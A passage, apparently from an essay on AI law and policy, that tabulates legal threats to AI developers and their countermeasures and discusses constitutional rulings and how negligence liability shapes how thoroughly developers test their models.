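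| Negligence and product liability | Liability shield | Lobbying and public anger | Seven years for guns |
| Suit to halt development | Dismissal or appeal | Legal fees | Months to years |
| Local data-centre votes | Build elsewhere | Delay and a less convenient site | Months to years |
| | State law overriding the town | Lobbying and local resentment | Six months in Denton |

Constitutional rulings are the hardest rules to change. Congress could undo the majority's reading of the 2018 supply-chain statute by rewriting the statute, but only a higher court or a constitutional amendment could undo Lin's finding that the government violated the First Amendment. That rule protects developers from the government, and the public has no equally firm protection from developers.

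Negligence law is still hard for a developer to plan around. A company deciding this month how thoroughly to test a model doesn't know whether anyone will be hurt, which state's courts would hear the case, or whether a law will shield developers from liability by then. Unless it is willing to risk that a legislature won't pass such a law, it has to test as though today's law will apply.
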